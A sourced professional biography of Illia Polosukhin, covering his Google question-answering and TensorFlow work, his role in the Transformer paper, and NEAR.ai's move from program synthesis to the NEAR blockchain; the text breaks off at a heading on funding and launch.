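# Illia Polosukhin: a professional biography, from Kharkiv and Google Research to NEAR Protocol and NEAR AI

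## Education in Kharkiv, first engineering work and question answering at Google

Illia Polosukhin is a Ukrainian-born software engineer and entrepreneur. He and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. He studied in Kharkiv, wrote data analysis software for Salford Systems, and worked at Google from 2014 to 2017. He then founded NEAR.ai with the engineer Alexander Skidanov, aiming to make computers write programs. From 2018 the company's work turned into NEAR Protocol, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and no single party owns). In 2023 he became chief executive of the NEAR Foundation, the Swiss non-profit that funds work around that blockchain. He returned to AI in 2024 with a new laboratory that has almost the same name as the first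 company, NEAR AI.

At Google, Polosukhin researched machines that answer questions about a text. The standard tool for this in the mid-2010s was the recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. It turns each word into a list of numbers, x, and keeps a second list, h, as a running summary of everything so far. At word t it computes a new summary from the old one and the new word: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where f is a function that the network learns in training. The best-known kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds learned gates that control what the summary keeps and drops, which helps over longer stretches of text. The main weakness of recurrent networks is that each summary depends on the previous one, so a 500-word article takes 500 steps in a row, even on a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once.

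### Kharkiv and Salford Systems

Polosukhin earned his degree at the Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute, where he studied from 2008 to 2013, according to its alumni page, *Illia Polosukhin*. A profile on the aggregator me.sh, also titled *Illia Polosukhin*, lists a 2007 start and a master's in applied mathematics and computer science.

The one-year difference affects the chronology of his first job. The same aggregator lists him as a software engineer at Salford Systems from February 2008 to January 2014, building tools for predictive analytics, text mining and "geo mining". He would have started there before university if he enrolled in the autumn of 2008, or during his first year if he enrolled in 2007. Either way, he worked for an American firm for all or nearly all of his degree, presumably from Ukraine. According to a copy of his Wikipedia article, *Illia Polosukhin*, he moved to San Diego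 after Kharkiv and later to Silicon Valley, but the article doesn't date either move. If he stayed in Kharkiv until he graduated, he could have spent at most a year in San Diego. No stronger source than the aggregator supports any of this, so the Salford dates are best treated as approximate.

Salford Systems dates its founding to 1983 and sold commercial versions of well-known statistical methods, including CART, RandomForests and TreeNet. CART builds a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of simple questions, such as whether a customer is over 40 or has missed a payment. TreeNet adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Customers used such models to detect fraud and manage risk. A notice from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2012), announcing a September 2012 talk in Sydney by the company's founder, Dan Steinberg, describes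 plans for a new version of the modeling package, strategies for large datasets on single servers with up to 2 terabytes of memory, and a version of TreeNet for Hadoop, a system that spreads data over many machines. These plans fit the "big data" in Polosukhin's job description, but the notice does not mention him, and which of these products he worked on remains unconfirmed.

### Question answering at Google

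Polosukhin said Google's "cat neuron" result drew him from Salford's decision trees to neural networks, speaking more than a decade later in *User-Owned AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Researchers had trained a network to compress and rebuild images from the internet, and found that one of its units corresponded to cats. Polosukhin concluded that neural networks now worked, but he thought the researchers should have used text because knowledge and intelligence lie there more than in images. He joined Google to apply deep learning to language. This led to question answering, because the most direct way to check the intelligence of a person or a machine is to ask it something.

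Polosukhin has said that part of his team's work went into the short answers that Google showed above its search results. He recalled that LSTMs were the best models available but were far too slow, taking "forever" to respond when given a batch of articles from the search results. He gave this account after the Transformer had made him well known, and hindsight may have shaped it, but he and his colleagues had made the same complaint in papers they wrote before the Transformer existed.

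Polosukhin seems to have managed the question-answering group and contributed to its papers, while someone else led each paper. me.sh lists him as an engineering manager who led a team of deep learning and language researchers from January 2014 to February 2017, and he too speaks of "my team". The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Illia Polosukhin*, lists him fourth of eight authors on the first question-answering paper and fourth of six on the second. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work.

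The first of them, *WikiReading* (Hewlett, Lacoste and colleagues, 2016), is a dataset. Neural networks need a great many examples, and most collections of questions and answers had only thousands. *WikiReading* provided millions without anyone having to write a question. It was built from Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as an item, a property and a value (Paris, country, France), by replacing each item with its Wikipedia article. The machine gets the article and the name of the property and has to produce the value. The answer appears word for word in the article in 45.6% of cases, as with the date that answers "start time" for *Breaking Bad*. In other cases the machine has to infer it, for example that the "country" of the Folkart Towers is Turkey, because the article places them in "the Turkish city of Izmir".

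The dataset covers 4.7 million articles and 867 properties. Hewlett and colleagues give the number of examples as 18.58 million in one passage and 18.87 million in another; their training, validation and test sets add up to the larger figure. They tested a range of existing models on the dataset, using a score close to plain accuracy. A linear model that only counts words scored 43.8%, and an LSTM that reads the words in order scored 68.0%. A pair of recurrent networks, one to read the article and one to write the answer word by word, scored highest at 71.8%. It used numbered placeholders for rare words so that the second network could copy names it had never seen. Word order mattered most for facts such as dates of birth, where a model that averages all the words scored 6% and the paired networks scored 83%.

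One of the models in the comparison used attention, which weights each word of the article by its relevance to the question. The model applied attention to the output of an LSTM, which still had to process all the text first. Adding attention raised the score from 68.0% to 69.3%.

Hewlett and colleagues cut off every article after 300 words (400 characters for the models that processed text one character at a time), although the average article was 489 words long. They wrote in their conclusion that document length "poses a problem for RNN-based models" (RNN stands for recurrent neural network), and suggested trying convolutional networks, which can process many small windows of text in parallel.

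*Coarse-to-Fine Question Answering for Long Documents* (Choi, Polosukhin and colleagues, 2016) addressed this problem. The first author, Eunsol Choi, was at the University of Washington. The Google authors included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the Transformer paper with Polosukhin and six others. The team kept the recurrent network but gave it much less text to process, modeling this on how a person skims a document and then studies the relevant part.

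A fast model skims the document first. It takes up to 35 sentences, averages the word vectors in each, does the same for the question, and passes each sentence-question pair through a small network that returns a score. The system converts these scores into a probability, p(s), for each sentence s. Averaging discards word order, which makes the model crude, but it can process the sentences in parallel. The system then passes only the one or two most probable sentences to a slower model, the same paired recurrent networks that had done best on WikiReading. That model now takes 35 or 70 steps instead of 300.

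Training was hard because the data contain the right answer but don't label the right sentence. A year like 2012 can appear many times in an article but be relevant to the question only once. Choi and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which is to treat the first sentence containing the answer as the correct one. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, worked better. The system samples a sentence, and the reward is the log of the probability that the slower model gives to the correct answer, y*, based on that sentence. Training increases the expected reward, the sum over all sentences of p(s) · log p(y* | s, question), so the faster model learns to favor sentences that lead to right answers, whether or not they contain the answer word for word. Because reinforcement learning is unstable, they began with the simple labels and gradually switched to rewards.

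They tested the system on three datasets: WikiReading itself; WikiReading Long, a harder subset with longer articles; and WikiSuggest, 3.47 million questions from Google's search suggestions, paired with the short answers that Google Search displayed. Accuracy on the test sets, in percent:

| Model | WikiReading Long | WikiSuggest | WikiReading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sentence only | 26.7 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
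| Recurrent network, first 300 words | 40.1 | 46.7 | 75.6 |
| Coarse-to-fine, one sentence | 40.1 | 45.4 | 73.0 |
| Coarse-to-fine, two sentences | 42.2 | 45.8 | 74.5 |

The reported speed-up of 3.5 to 6.7 times applies to encoding the document, one question at a time, on an ordinary Intel processor. The one-sentence version was 6.7 times as fast as the slow model but only tied with it on long articles. The two-sentence version was 3.5 times as fast and scored about two points higher than the slow model on those articles. On the other two datasets, the slow model stayed slightly ahead.

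In the right-hand column, a model that saw only the first sentence of each WikiReading article got 71.0%, less than five points behind one that read 300 words, so the full dataset was a weak test of reading at length. Choi and colleagues therefore built the harder subset. They also checked fifty WikiSuggest examples by hand and found that 26% had wrong answers and another 20% had no supporting evidence in the document.

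This method worked around the speed problem without solving it. The recurrent network still processed text sequentially, and the method depends on the question being answerable from one or two sentences. Within months, Polosukhin and Uszkoreit were working on the Transformer, which dropped the recurrent network.

A third paper, Natural Questions, appeared in 2019, two years after Polosukhin had left Google. Its dataset fixed problems with the earlier ones: WikiReading's "questions" were only database properties, and WikiSuggest's were real but noisy. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) describes each example as a real google.com query paired with a Wikipedia page, on which annotators have marked a passage that answers the query and, where possible, a shorter span with the answer itself. Both can be empty, so a system also has to recognize when the page holds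 no answer. The dataset has 307,373 training examples, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing. *Enhancing Retrieval Performance* (2024) gives the human upper bound as 87% for the passage and 76% for the short answer, on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing answers.

Polosukhin is eighth of the 18 authors in dblp's record, which also includes Uszkoreit, Llion Jones and Matthew Kelcey from the earlier papers. He presumably did his part of the work before he left, and his contribution to this paper is the least certain of the three.

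### skflow and TensorFlow

His other work at Google was on software tools, and the evidence that he played a leading part in it is much stronger. Google released TensorFlow, its library for building neural networks, in November 2015. Programmers using it had to define a model as a graph of mathematical operations. In *Introduction to Scikit Flow*, Tang (2016) described the people this shut out as data scientists and students who knew the standard algorithms well but had never done deep learning. Many of them used scikit-learn, a Python library that trains a model with the command "fit" and applies it with "predict".

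Polosukhin and Yuan Tang, an engineer at Uptake Technologies in Chicago, built skflow, which put those two commands on top of TensorFlow. A user could define a network with three hidden layers in one line and train it in the next. Users who needed more than the ready-made models could write their own in ordinary TensorFlow code and still train them with "fit". TensorFlow's project page, *Scikit Flow*, gives the aim as getting people started on "predictive analytics and data mining", which was Salford's business, so Polosukhin knew these users from six years of making software for them.

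The code history supports his claim to the project. In ecosyste.ms' *skflow*, a public record of the repository, 242 of 471 commits are under his name, 188 are under Tang's, and nobody else has more than eight. A commit is one saved set of changes, large or small, so the count is only a rough guide to how much each person contributed. Google later moved skflow into TensorFlow under the name TF.Learn. In *TF.Learn*, Tang (2016) thanked Polosukhin as the module's "co-creator".

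By 2017 the idea had grown into a larger effort. Cheng, Haque and colleagues (2017), in *TensorFlow Estimators*, wanted a framework that would take current machine learning methods into production. Simple interfaces tend to offer a fixed set of models, and deep learning was changing too fast for any such set to stay current. They therefore let the user supply the model and had a standard wrapper, the Estimator, handle the work around it, rather than trying to describe every possible design in a special configuration language. TF.Learn already had such wrappers, and Tang had explained that a custom model inside an Estimator could train across many machines with no extra code from its author. Polosukhin is one of 15 authors, listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The corresponding authors are Clemens Mewald and Martin Wicke.

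Polosukhin helped create TensorFlow's simplified interface and made about half of its commits. TWIML AI describes him as "a key contributor to the development of TensorFlow" in its podcast guest biography, *Illia Polosukhin*. That description is fair for the interface but too broad for TensorFlow as a whole. The 2015 paper that introduced the library lists 40 authors, and he is not among them.

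## His part in the Transformer paper

Polosukhin traces the Transformer partly to his question-answering work. On The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled wanting a model that could take in a whole set of search results "as much in parallel as possible" and then work out an answer.

Other accounts trace the project to a discussion about translation. According to Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg column, it began in 2017 when Polosukhin, then 25, had lunch in a Google canteen with Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit, who had been exploring attention the year before. They discussed using attention to translate more efficiently. Polosukhin remembered Google's Chinese-to-Russian translation as "terrible".

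Recall's *Illia Polosukhin On Inventing The Tech Behind Generative AI At Google* (2024), an automatic summary of a video interview, credits Uszkoreit with the idea of using attention to read a whole document at once and answer questions about it. Reading in parallel would help with both question answering and translation, and the team published its results on translation.

### How self-attention works

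To interpret "it" in the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired," a model has to connect the word to "animal". A recurrent network has to keep "animal" in its running summary through the five words in between. Self-attention compares "it" with every word in the sentence directly.

Each word starts as a list of numbers. The model multiplies that list by three learned matrices to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It matches the query of one word against the keys of all the words to decide how relevant each of them is, then mixes their values in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this for all the words at once:

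Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and each query or key has d_k entries. QK^T multiplies every query by every key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, giving one score for each pair of words.

Suppose d_k = 4 and the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the key for "animal" is also (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 4. If the key for "street" is (1, −1, 1, −1), the score is 0. Dividing by √4 turns these scores into 2 and 0. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The new list for "it" is 0.88 times the value of "animal" plus 0.12 times the value of "street". This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the rest of the sentence. A real model learns its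 matrices from data and gives every word a weight, including "it" itself.

Without the division, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. Scores tend to grow with d_k because each one is a sum of d_k products. Large scores push the softmax weights towards 0 or 1, where a small change in a score barely changes them, so the gradients used in training are small. In this example, the weights would be about a third as sensitive to a change in the scores without the division.

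The full model runs eight of these calculations side by side in each attention layer, each with its own matrices and with d_k = 64. This lets it track different kinds of relationship separately instead of averaging them together, with a similar amount of total computation. Because the formula ignores word order, the model adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's list to mark its position. Six layers process the input and six more generate the output. The model still produces output one word at a time, but it processes the input in parallel, which had been the slow part in Polosukhin's search problem.

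A self-attention layer needs the same small number of sequential steps for a text of any length, while a recurrent layer needs 1,000 for a 1,000-word text. The total arithmetic grows roughly as n²·d for self-attention and n·d² for a recurrent layer, where n is the number of words and d is the length of the list of numbers representing each word, 512 in the standard model. For a 50-word sentence, self-attention takes about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. For 1,000 words, self-attention takes 512 million, about twice the recurrent layer's 262 million, but a chip can do most of the self-attention operations simultaneously.

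Self-attention therefore requires the most computation on long documents, which had motivated Polosukhin's group. For very long texts, Vaswani and colleagues suggested letting each word attend only to its neighbors. In 2024, co-author Aidan Gomez still listed the computing resources needed for long inputs among the design's weaknesses, according to VentureBeat's *Attention is All You Need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*.

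### The 2017 results

The main tests were translation from English into German and French, scored with BLEU. BLEU scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also appear in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short. The measure is rough because a good translation that uses different words gets a low score.

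The larger Transformer scored 28.4 on German and 41.8 on French after 3.5 days of training on eight graphics chips (GPUs). The best earlier results in the comparison were 26.36 and 41.29, both from ensembles, which combine several trained models. The improvement on French was small, but Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the earlier ensemble had taken about 50 times as much computation to train. A smaller Transformer, trained in 12 hours, also beat every earlier system on German, with 27.3, but its French score of 38.1 was below those of all the earlier systems listed.

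### Who did what

The paper's first footnote says that the eight authors contributed equally and that their order is random. It then describes what each of them did:

| Author | Contribution according to the footnote |
| --- | --- |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea |
| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first Transformer models with Polosukhin; worked on every aspect of the project |
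| Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first Transformer models with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled attention formula, the parallel attention calculations and the position markers; worked on nearly every detail |
| Niki Parmar | Designed, built, tuned and evaluated a great many variants |
| Llion Jones | Tried new variants; responsible for the first codebase, efficient inference and visualizations |
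| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed and built parts of tensor2tensor, the software that replaced the first codebase and greatly improved the results |

The sentence about Polosukhin is easy to misread: "Ashish, with Illia, designed and implemented the first Transformer models and has been crucially ...". The singular verb "has" means that the second half describes only Vaswani. The next sentence supports this reading by calling Shazeer "the other person involved in nearly every detail", which implies that only one such person had already been mentioned. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, nevertheless introduced Polosukhin by applying both halves to him and "another coauthor".

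Later accounts mostly agree with the footnote on who contributed the central ideas. Uszkoreit, quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Jakob Uszkoreit*, described his main contribution as proposing that self-attention could replace recurrence. *AI Transformed*, a profile of Shazeer, credits him with multi-headed self-attention.

Polosukhin's strongest claim to credit is for building the first prototype. NBC DFW (2024), carrying a CNBC interview, reports that he went back to his desk after a brainstorming lunch and built "what may have been the very first transformer". The paper's footnote credits the first models to him and Vaswani together. He may have written a quick version alone before they developed it together, but nothing from the time confirms that, so joint credit is the safer description.

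The published model probably differed a good deal from that prototype. Shazeer proposed the final form of the attention formula, other people replaced the original code, and the team removed parts of the model. Jones recalled at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2024 that they had been "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and that it began to improve instead. Seven of the paper's eight authors appeared on stage together for the first time at that conference; Parmar could not attend.

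That panel added little about who did what. In NVIDIA's account, the authors talked about the limits of recurrent networks and their hopes for something better than the Transformer. Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and Transformers to internal combustion, and Polosukhin added, "Now we're just waiting for the fusion". Gomez said they had aimed from "day zero" to handle every kind of data, from text to biological sequences. The design's later spread was therefore partly intended, though the 2017 experiments were much narrower.

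The same NVIDIA article and Advisor Perspectives both call Vaswani the "lead author". In USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023), an article from Vaswani's former university, an admirer of his early work refers to "Ashish's transformer paper". His name comes first, which in most papers would mean he led the work, but here the order was random. The footnote does give him an unusually broad role, which lends the "lead author" label some support. It doesn't support profiles that call Polosukhin the paper's author, as if he had written it alone.

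His time on the project also seems to have been short. Advisor Perspectives says about five months passed between the lunch and the finished paper, which the team posted online on June 12, 2017. That would place the lunch around January, and Polosukhin reportedly left Google in February. If both dates are right, he had only weeks to work on the Transformer as a Google employee. The date of the lunch is approximate, but a brief, early role fits the footnote, which credits him with the first models and nothing later.

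### Leaving Google for XIX.ai

Polosukhin was the first of the eight authors to leave Google. The last, Jones, confirmed his departure in July 2023. The paper shows that Polosukhin had already left, since it lists him with a private email address and no current employer, while most of the other authors have Google addresses.

He told The Cognitive Revolution that he left Google because AI was advancing faster and faster and he wanted to build products with it. He gave a related reason in the CNBC interview carried by NBC DFW, where he praised Google's research environment but said that getting something to users there meant going through many processes, including security rules he considered justified. He also said it made no sense for Google to launch anything that was "not a $1 billion idea".

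Polosukhin left Google before the paper came out, so the company's later handling of the Transformer can't have been his reason for leaving, although retellings tend to mention the two together. A column in Advisor Perspectives describes him as already preparing to go when the project began, and argues that this made him more willing than most of his colleagues to try something risky. That is plausible, since someone about to leave had less to lose if an unpopular idea failed.

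Accounts of Polosukhin's career usually go straight from Google to Near, as do the CNBC report and his own telling on The Cognitive Revolution. But the 2017 conference version of the question-answering paper by Choi and colleagues lists his affiliation as XIX.ai, with a note that he had done the work at Google.

XIX.ai was a San Francisco start-up trying to make phones anticipate what their owners would do next. In March 2017 a VentureBeat reporter found three people at the company: Emil Mikhailov, who ran the business side; Alexander Skidanov, who wrote most of the early code; and Polosukhin. Mikhailov and Skidanov had met about a year earlier in a coffee shop, where Skidanov was reading a machine learning paper that Mikhailov had also read. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted them in November 2016.

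Their main product was Xix One, a replacement for the Android home screen. It showed upcoming events and recent emails, and predicted which apps the user would want. Android Authority's *Xix.ai wants to save you wasted time on your Android phone* (2017) describes the technology as a recurrent neural network that learned from the user's actions. Polosukhin had moved to the company within weeks of working on the Transformer, which was designed to replace recurrent networks.

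VentureBeat attributes only one feature to him, a nightly check-in. Before bedtime, the app asked users how their day had been, and they chose a smiling, blank or frowning face. The answers were meant to help the software learn which events people liked and make better suggestions. When a Y Combinator partner complained that the launcher looked bad and was too restrictive, the team rebuilt it in two weeks and kept his check-in. The longer-term plan was for software to operate virtual copies of a user's phone in the cloud, carry information from one app to another, and ask the user only for approval.

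Sources differ on whether Polosukhin was a founder. Zonebourse, a company database, lists all three men as founders in *Postes actifs de Emil Mikhailov*. VentureBeat calls Mikhailov and Skidanov the two founders, and its history of the company begins while Polosukhin was still at Google. He most likely joined an existing project and received founder status. Y Combinator now names only Mikhailov, but it does so under "Active Founders", so the omission is weak evidence of who was there in 2017.

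Mikhailov later moved the company into a different business, a face-recognition sign-in system called Entry. Polosukhin and Skidanov worked together on a phone assistant, which most accounts of their partnership omit, before leaving to start NEAR.ai in 2017.

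## NEAR.ai and the change from AI to a blockchain, 2017–2020

Alexander Skidanov grew up in Izhevsk, Russia, and was a competitive programmer. His university team placed third in the 2008 finals of the ICPC, the main student programming contest, which got him a job at Microsoft. He worked on the Bing search engine from 2009 to 2011, then became the first engineer at MemSQL, a database start-up, where he spent five years working on sharding (splitting one database across many machines). In a 2020 ForkLog interview, *Bitcoin’s Level of Security Isn’t Necessary for Most Blockchain Use Cases*, he said he met Polosukhin in 2016 and already knew of him through a mutual acquaintance in Kharkiv.

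Polosukhin and Skidanov wanted to teach machines to code with NEAR.ai. Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that this would let everyone do things with a computer that normally only a few developers can. Skidanov had even higher hopes for AI, and in 2015 had thought that something like the technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, might be a year away. The founders' slogan was "Singularity is NEAR!", according to NEAR's timeline.

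This field, called program synthesis, aims to get a computer to write a program from a description or from examples of what it should do. *How NEAR is formed*, an unsigned Binance repost of what seems to be a 2018 account by the founders, traces the company to papers they saw at ICLR 2017, a machine learning conference. They wanted to build a benchmark that would do for program synthesis what ImageNet had done for image recognition.

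### Neural Program Search

In *Neural Program Search*, Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018) combined a neural network with a more traditional search through possible programs. The system takes a short description of a task and a few examples of inputs and outputs, and generates a program in a small Lisp-based language that they designed for it. Each program is a tree, with a function at the top and its arguments on the branches below.

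A recurrent network processes the description, and a second one estimates which symbol belongs in each empty position of the tree. For "given an array, find the sum of its elements", the search starts with an empty tree. The network might assign a higher probability to "reduce", which combines a whole list into one value, than to "+". The system keeps both partial trees in a queue, takes the more probable one and fills its next empty position. The first argument of "reduce" has to be a list, so the system tries only symbols that produce lists. It runs each complete program, such as (reduce a 0 +), on three sample tests. The search stops when a program passes or after 100 complete programs.

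The search needs the network because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with tree depth. Polosukhin and Skidanov estimated it at about 10^(2^D) for trees of depth D, which is 100 million at depth 3 and 10^256 at depth 8, roughly the average depth in their test set.

They also had to make their own data. For AlgoLisp, they took several dozen homework tasks from basic computer science courses and generated variations by changing details ("even" to "prime", for example) and feeding one task into another. This gave 79,214 training tasks and 10,940 test tasks. A program counted as correct if it passed seven further tests that the search had not used. Accuracy on the test set, in percent:

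| What guides the program | Network alone | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, program written as a tree | 61.0 | 85.8 |
| Description, program written as a sequence | 54.1 | 72.3 |
| Input and output examples only | 2.2 | 12.8 |
| No network | – | 0.6 |

The combination clearly beat either part alone. Some of the gain came from the search checking its answers against three tests that the description-only networks were not given.

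The data is the bigger limitation. Polosukhin and Skidanov thought a model trained on so few kinds of homework was unlikely to generalize to new types of algorithm, and they wrote that collecting enough human descriptions for each type of problem would be "prohibitively expensive". The generator also seems to have made mistakes, since one example printed in the paper pairs "divisible by two" with a function named "is_odd".

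### NAPS

For *NAPS*, Zavershynskyi, Skidanov and Polosukhin (2018) used real solutions from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and paid people from that community to describe them. The workers saw only the program, not the original problem, and described it as a set of instructions at as high a level as they could. A typical description was to take the smaller of two numbers, compute a third of their sum, and return the lesser of the two results. This removed the stories that contest authors wrap around their problems. It also removed much of the reasoning, because the description already contained the method.

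NAPS has 2,231 training examples and 485 test examples with human-written descriptions. Of the training examples, 582 are complete programs and 1,649 are fragments. Another 16,410 solutions had no human-written description, so the team generated 300 artificial descriptions for each, imitating the style of the human-written ones.

The best model solved 8.8% of the test problems, or about 43 of the 485, even though the task was supposed to be the easy version of competitive programming. The model wrote programs as trees and could try 64 candidates against sample tests. A plain sequence model solved none. The drop from 85.8% to 8.8% can't be attributed to human language alone, because the NAPS programs were also longer and in a richer programming language.

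Skidanov explained one reason in *Are we close to machines solving ICPC problems?* (2018), a post on Codeforces. A model that gets each symbol right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in a 200-symbol program with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A single mistake usually breaks a program, although a translation with one wrong word can still be usable. He also estimated that only about 17,000 easy contest problems with solutions could be collected for training.

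### Why they left AI for a blockchain

Polosukhin usually attributes the change to the difficulty of paying the people who wrote the data. On The Cognitive Revolution, he described them as computer science students in developing countries, who could earn a reasonable few dollars a day from tasks that paid a few cents each. Students in China had WeChat Pay but no bank accounts. Ukrainian law required people to sell half of any dollars they received, and PayPal and TransferWise didn't work everywhere. In AlphaGrowth's *Building the Future of User-Owned Al and Open Web with NEAR Protocol* (2025), he gave 15 cents as an example of a payment. A 15-cent fee would double the cost of such a payment. According to NEAR's timeline, the founders tried paying through Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for running programs, and found it unsuitable.

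Skidanov's Codeforces post supports part of this. Published on May 30, 2018, before the move to blockchain was public, it advertises paid work to an international community, with an urgent request for speakers of Japanese and Romanian. But the company had already managed to pay its workers more than $10,000 and was starting three more projects that day. The post doesn't mention payment problems, but this means little because an advertisement for workers would be unlikely to mention them. It is more significant that Skidanov didn't mention them when he explained the change to ForkLog in 2020. The payment problem was probably real, but it seems too small to account for a new company.

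The poor technical results were a stronger reason to leave AI than the payment problem. Skidanov told ForkLog that the team had investigated program synthesis and found it "impossible at the time". Polosukhin told CoinDesk in 2023 that "nothing worked particularly well". NEAR's official history also lists the technical failure first and payment as the "second problem".

Polosukhin now blames a lack of computing power and thinks the team had 10 to 100 times too little. He may well be right about what the goal required, but the founders mainly blamed other problems in 2018. Skidanov's post lists three obstacles: too little clean data, missing background knowledge, and errors that build up over a long program. The networks in Neural Program Search were also small, with layers of 100 units, about a fifth of the standard Transformer's width. The published experiments therefore don't show that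 the team had reached the limit of its hardware. Polosukhin recalls that they were trying to make up for the lack of computing power with better data, which fits both papers.

Poor results explain why they would give up on AI, and Skidanov's account of their conversations with developers helps explain why they chose blockchain. He said that while moving away from program synthesis, they had talked to many developers, including some who worked on blockchains. The blockchain developers told him that half of their applications couldn't launch because the existing networks were slow, expensive and complicated. He came to think that two other barriers mattered more than speed. Programmers had to learn Solidity, Ethereum's difficult language, and users had to install a wallet, save a recovery phrase, send a passport to an exchange and wait days for their first coins, "just to play a game".

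Two reposted accounts link the AI work to blockchain more directly. The Binance text describes the founders exploring how to automatically generate smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Coinlive's *Near.ai → NEAR Protocol → NEAR AI*, a repost of an article by the investor IOSG, attributes the idea to their advisers. Neither is a strong source, but the story is compatible with Skidanov's: the founders looked for a use for program synthesis and found a problem better suited to a database engineer.

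Money could also have drawn them to blockchain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised $300 million for its first cryptocurrency fund in 2018 and $515 million for its second in April 2020, as Hackett reported in *Andreessen Horowitz doubles down on ‘crypto’ with new $515 million fund* (2020). A blockchain company could raise money by selling investors tokens it had not yet created, whereas NEAR.ai's model solved only 8.8% of its test problems.

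The investors' accounts only partly support this explanation. Homebrew, the seed investor, wrote in *NEAR* (2019) that it had backed Skidanov and Polosukhin when the market opportunity was "basically unknown". Most of the crypto specialists named in that post joined the $12.1 million round of July 2019, well after the change, although IOSG says it invested in 2018. Skidanov also told ForkLog that first-round investors received rights to shares in the company as well as tokens, so they would still own part of the company if the blockchain failed and the team moved on to something else. They were betting at least partly on the team. Crypto money made it much easier to stay in blockchain, but there is no good evidence that it caused the move.

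The timing is also less certain than the founders' retellings suggest. Polosukhin says the company went from three people working on AI to nine working on a blockchain within a week. The numbers are plausible, since NAPS has three authors and Skidanov also remembers a starting team of nine. Skidanov agreed with ForkLog's interviewer that they had started in late 2017, but his Codeforces post shows the company was still hiring for AI work at the end of May 2018. They may have begun looking at blockchains earlier, but the full switch most likely came in mid-2018 or later. Bowen Wang, an early colleague, told AlphaGrowth he joined because of the program synthesis paper, before there was any blockchain work.

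The founders expected to finish the blockchain in six months, use it themselves and return to AI.

### Proof of stake and Nightshade

A blockchain keeps transactions in an agreed order, in batches called blocks. The main danger is that two versions of the history could exist, with a buyer paying for something in one and keeping the money in the other. Bitcoin makes a false history expensive by requiring a lot of computation for each block. NEAR uses proof of stake, in which the computers that confirm transactions, called validators, lock up tokens that they can lose if they cheat.

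A block becomes final when validators holding more than two-thirds of the locked tokens, or stake, have approved it. If two conflicting blocks both became final, the two groups of validators approving them would overlap by more than one-third of the total stake, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Honest validators never approve both blocks, so the whole overlap would have to be dishonest. Conflicting blocks therefore can't both become final as long as at least two-thirds of the stake is honest.

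If attackers held 34% of the stake and could stop two honest groups of 33% each from hearing each other, they could approve one history with the first group and another with the second, giving each history 67%. With 30%, the attack would fail because each honest group would have 35%, so each history would get only 65%, less than the required two-thirds. Skidanov called an attack with a third of the stake theoretically possible but very hard in practice. Attackers with more than two-thirds wouldn't need to deceive anyone. Attackers who hold a third can also stop the network by refusing to approve anything.

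On The Cognitive Revolution, Polosukhin said penalties grow with the share of stake involved. A validator with 0.01% of the stake and a badly configured computer loses a small multiple of that percentage, while a large coordinated group can lose everything. He said most cases so far had been mistakes.

Proof of stake doesn't by itself make a blockchain fast. If every validator processes every transaction, adding validators doesn't increase capacity. Ethereum could handle fewer than 20 transactions a second at the time, according to NEAR's *Sharding Design*, and demand pushed up its fees. Sharding, Skidanov's specialty at MemSQL, divides the accounts and the work among groups of validators that run in parallel.

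Small groups of validators are easier to corrupt. If 100 equal validators were split evenly among ten shards, seven conspirators in the same shard would have more than two-thirds of its votes but only 7% of the whole network's. Skidanov and Polosukhin addressed this in their design paper, *Nightshade* (2019). Nightshade has a single chain, as The Block's *NEAR launches new scalability measure originally proposed by Vitalik Buterin* explains, whereas many sharded systems run a separate chain for each shard. Each shard produces a piece of every block, which HackerNoon's *Nightshade a new approach to blockchain sharding* calls a "chunk". An early outline, *NightShade (was: Whale Fishing)*, described a design with 100 block producers and 100 shards, in which each producer would cover about four shards and each shard would therefore have about four producers.

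The original plan also relied on "fishermen", extra participants who would check the shards' work. In a 2025 ForkLog interview, *300 times faster than Ethereum*, Polosukhin said this approach was slow, needed its own incentive system and scaled badly. The team replaced it with stateless validation, in which validators receive a piece of a block and all the data needed to check it, so they don't have to store the shard's accounts. By then the network had nine shards.

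Skidanov acknowledged in 2020 that sharding makes a blockchain's full history harder to check. Bitcoin handles about seven transactions a second, so almost anyone can check its entire history. A network of 100 shards, each handling 200 transactions a second, would produce 20,000 a second, and checking them all would take enormous resources. He thought this was acceptable for small purchases but recommended Bitcoin to anyone sending a billion dollars.

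### Funding and launch, 2019–2020

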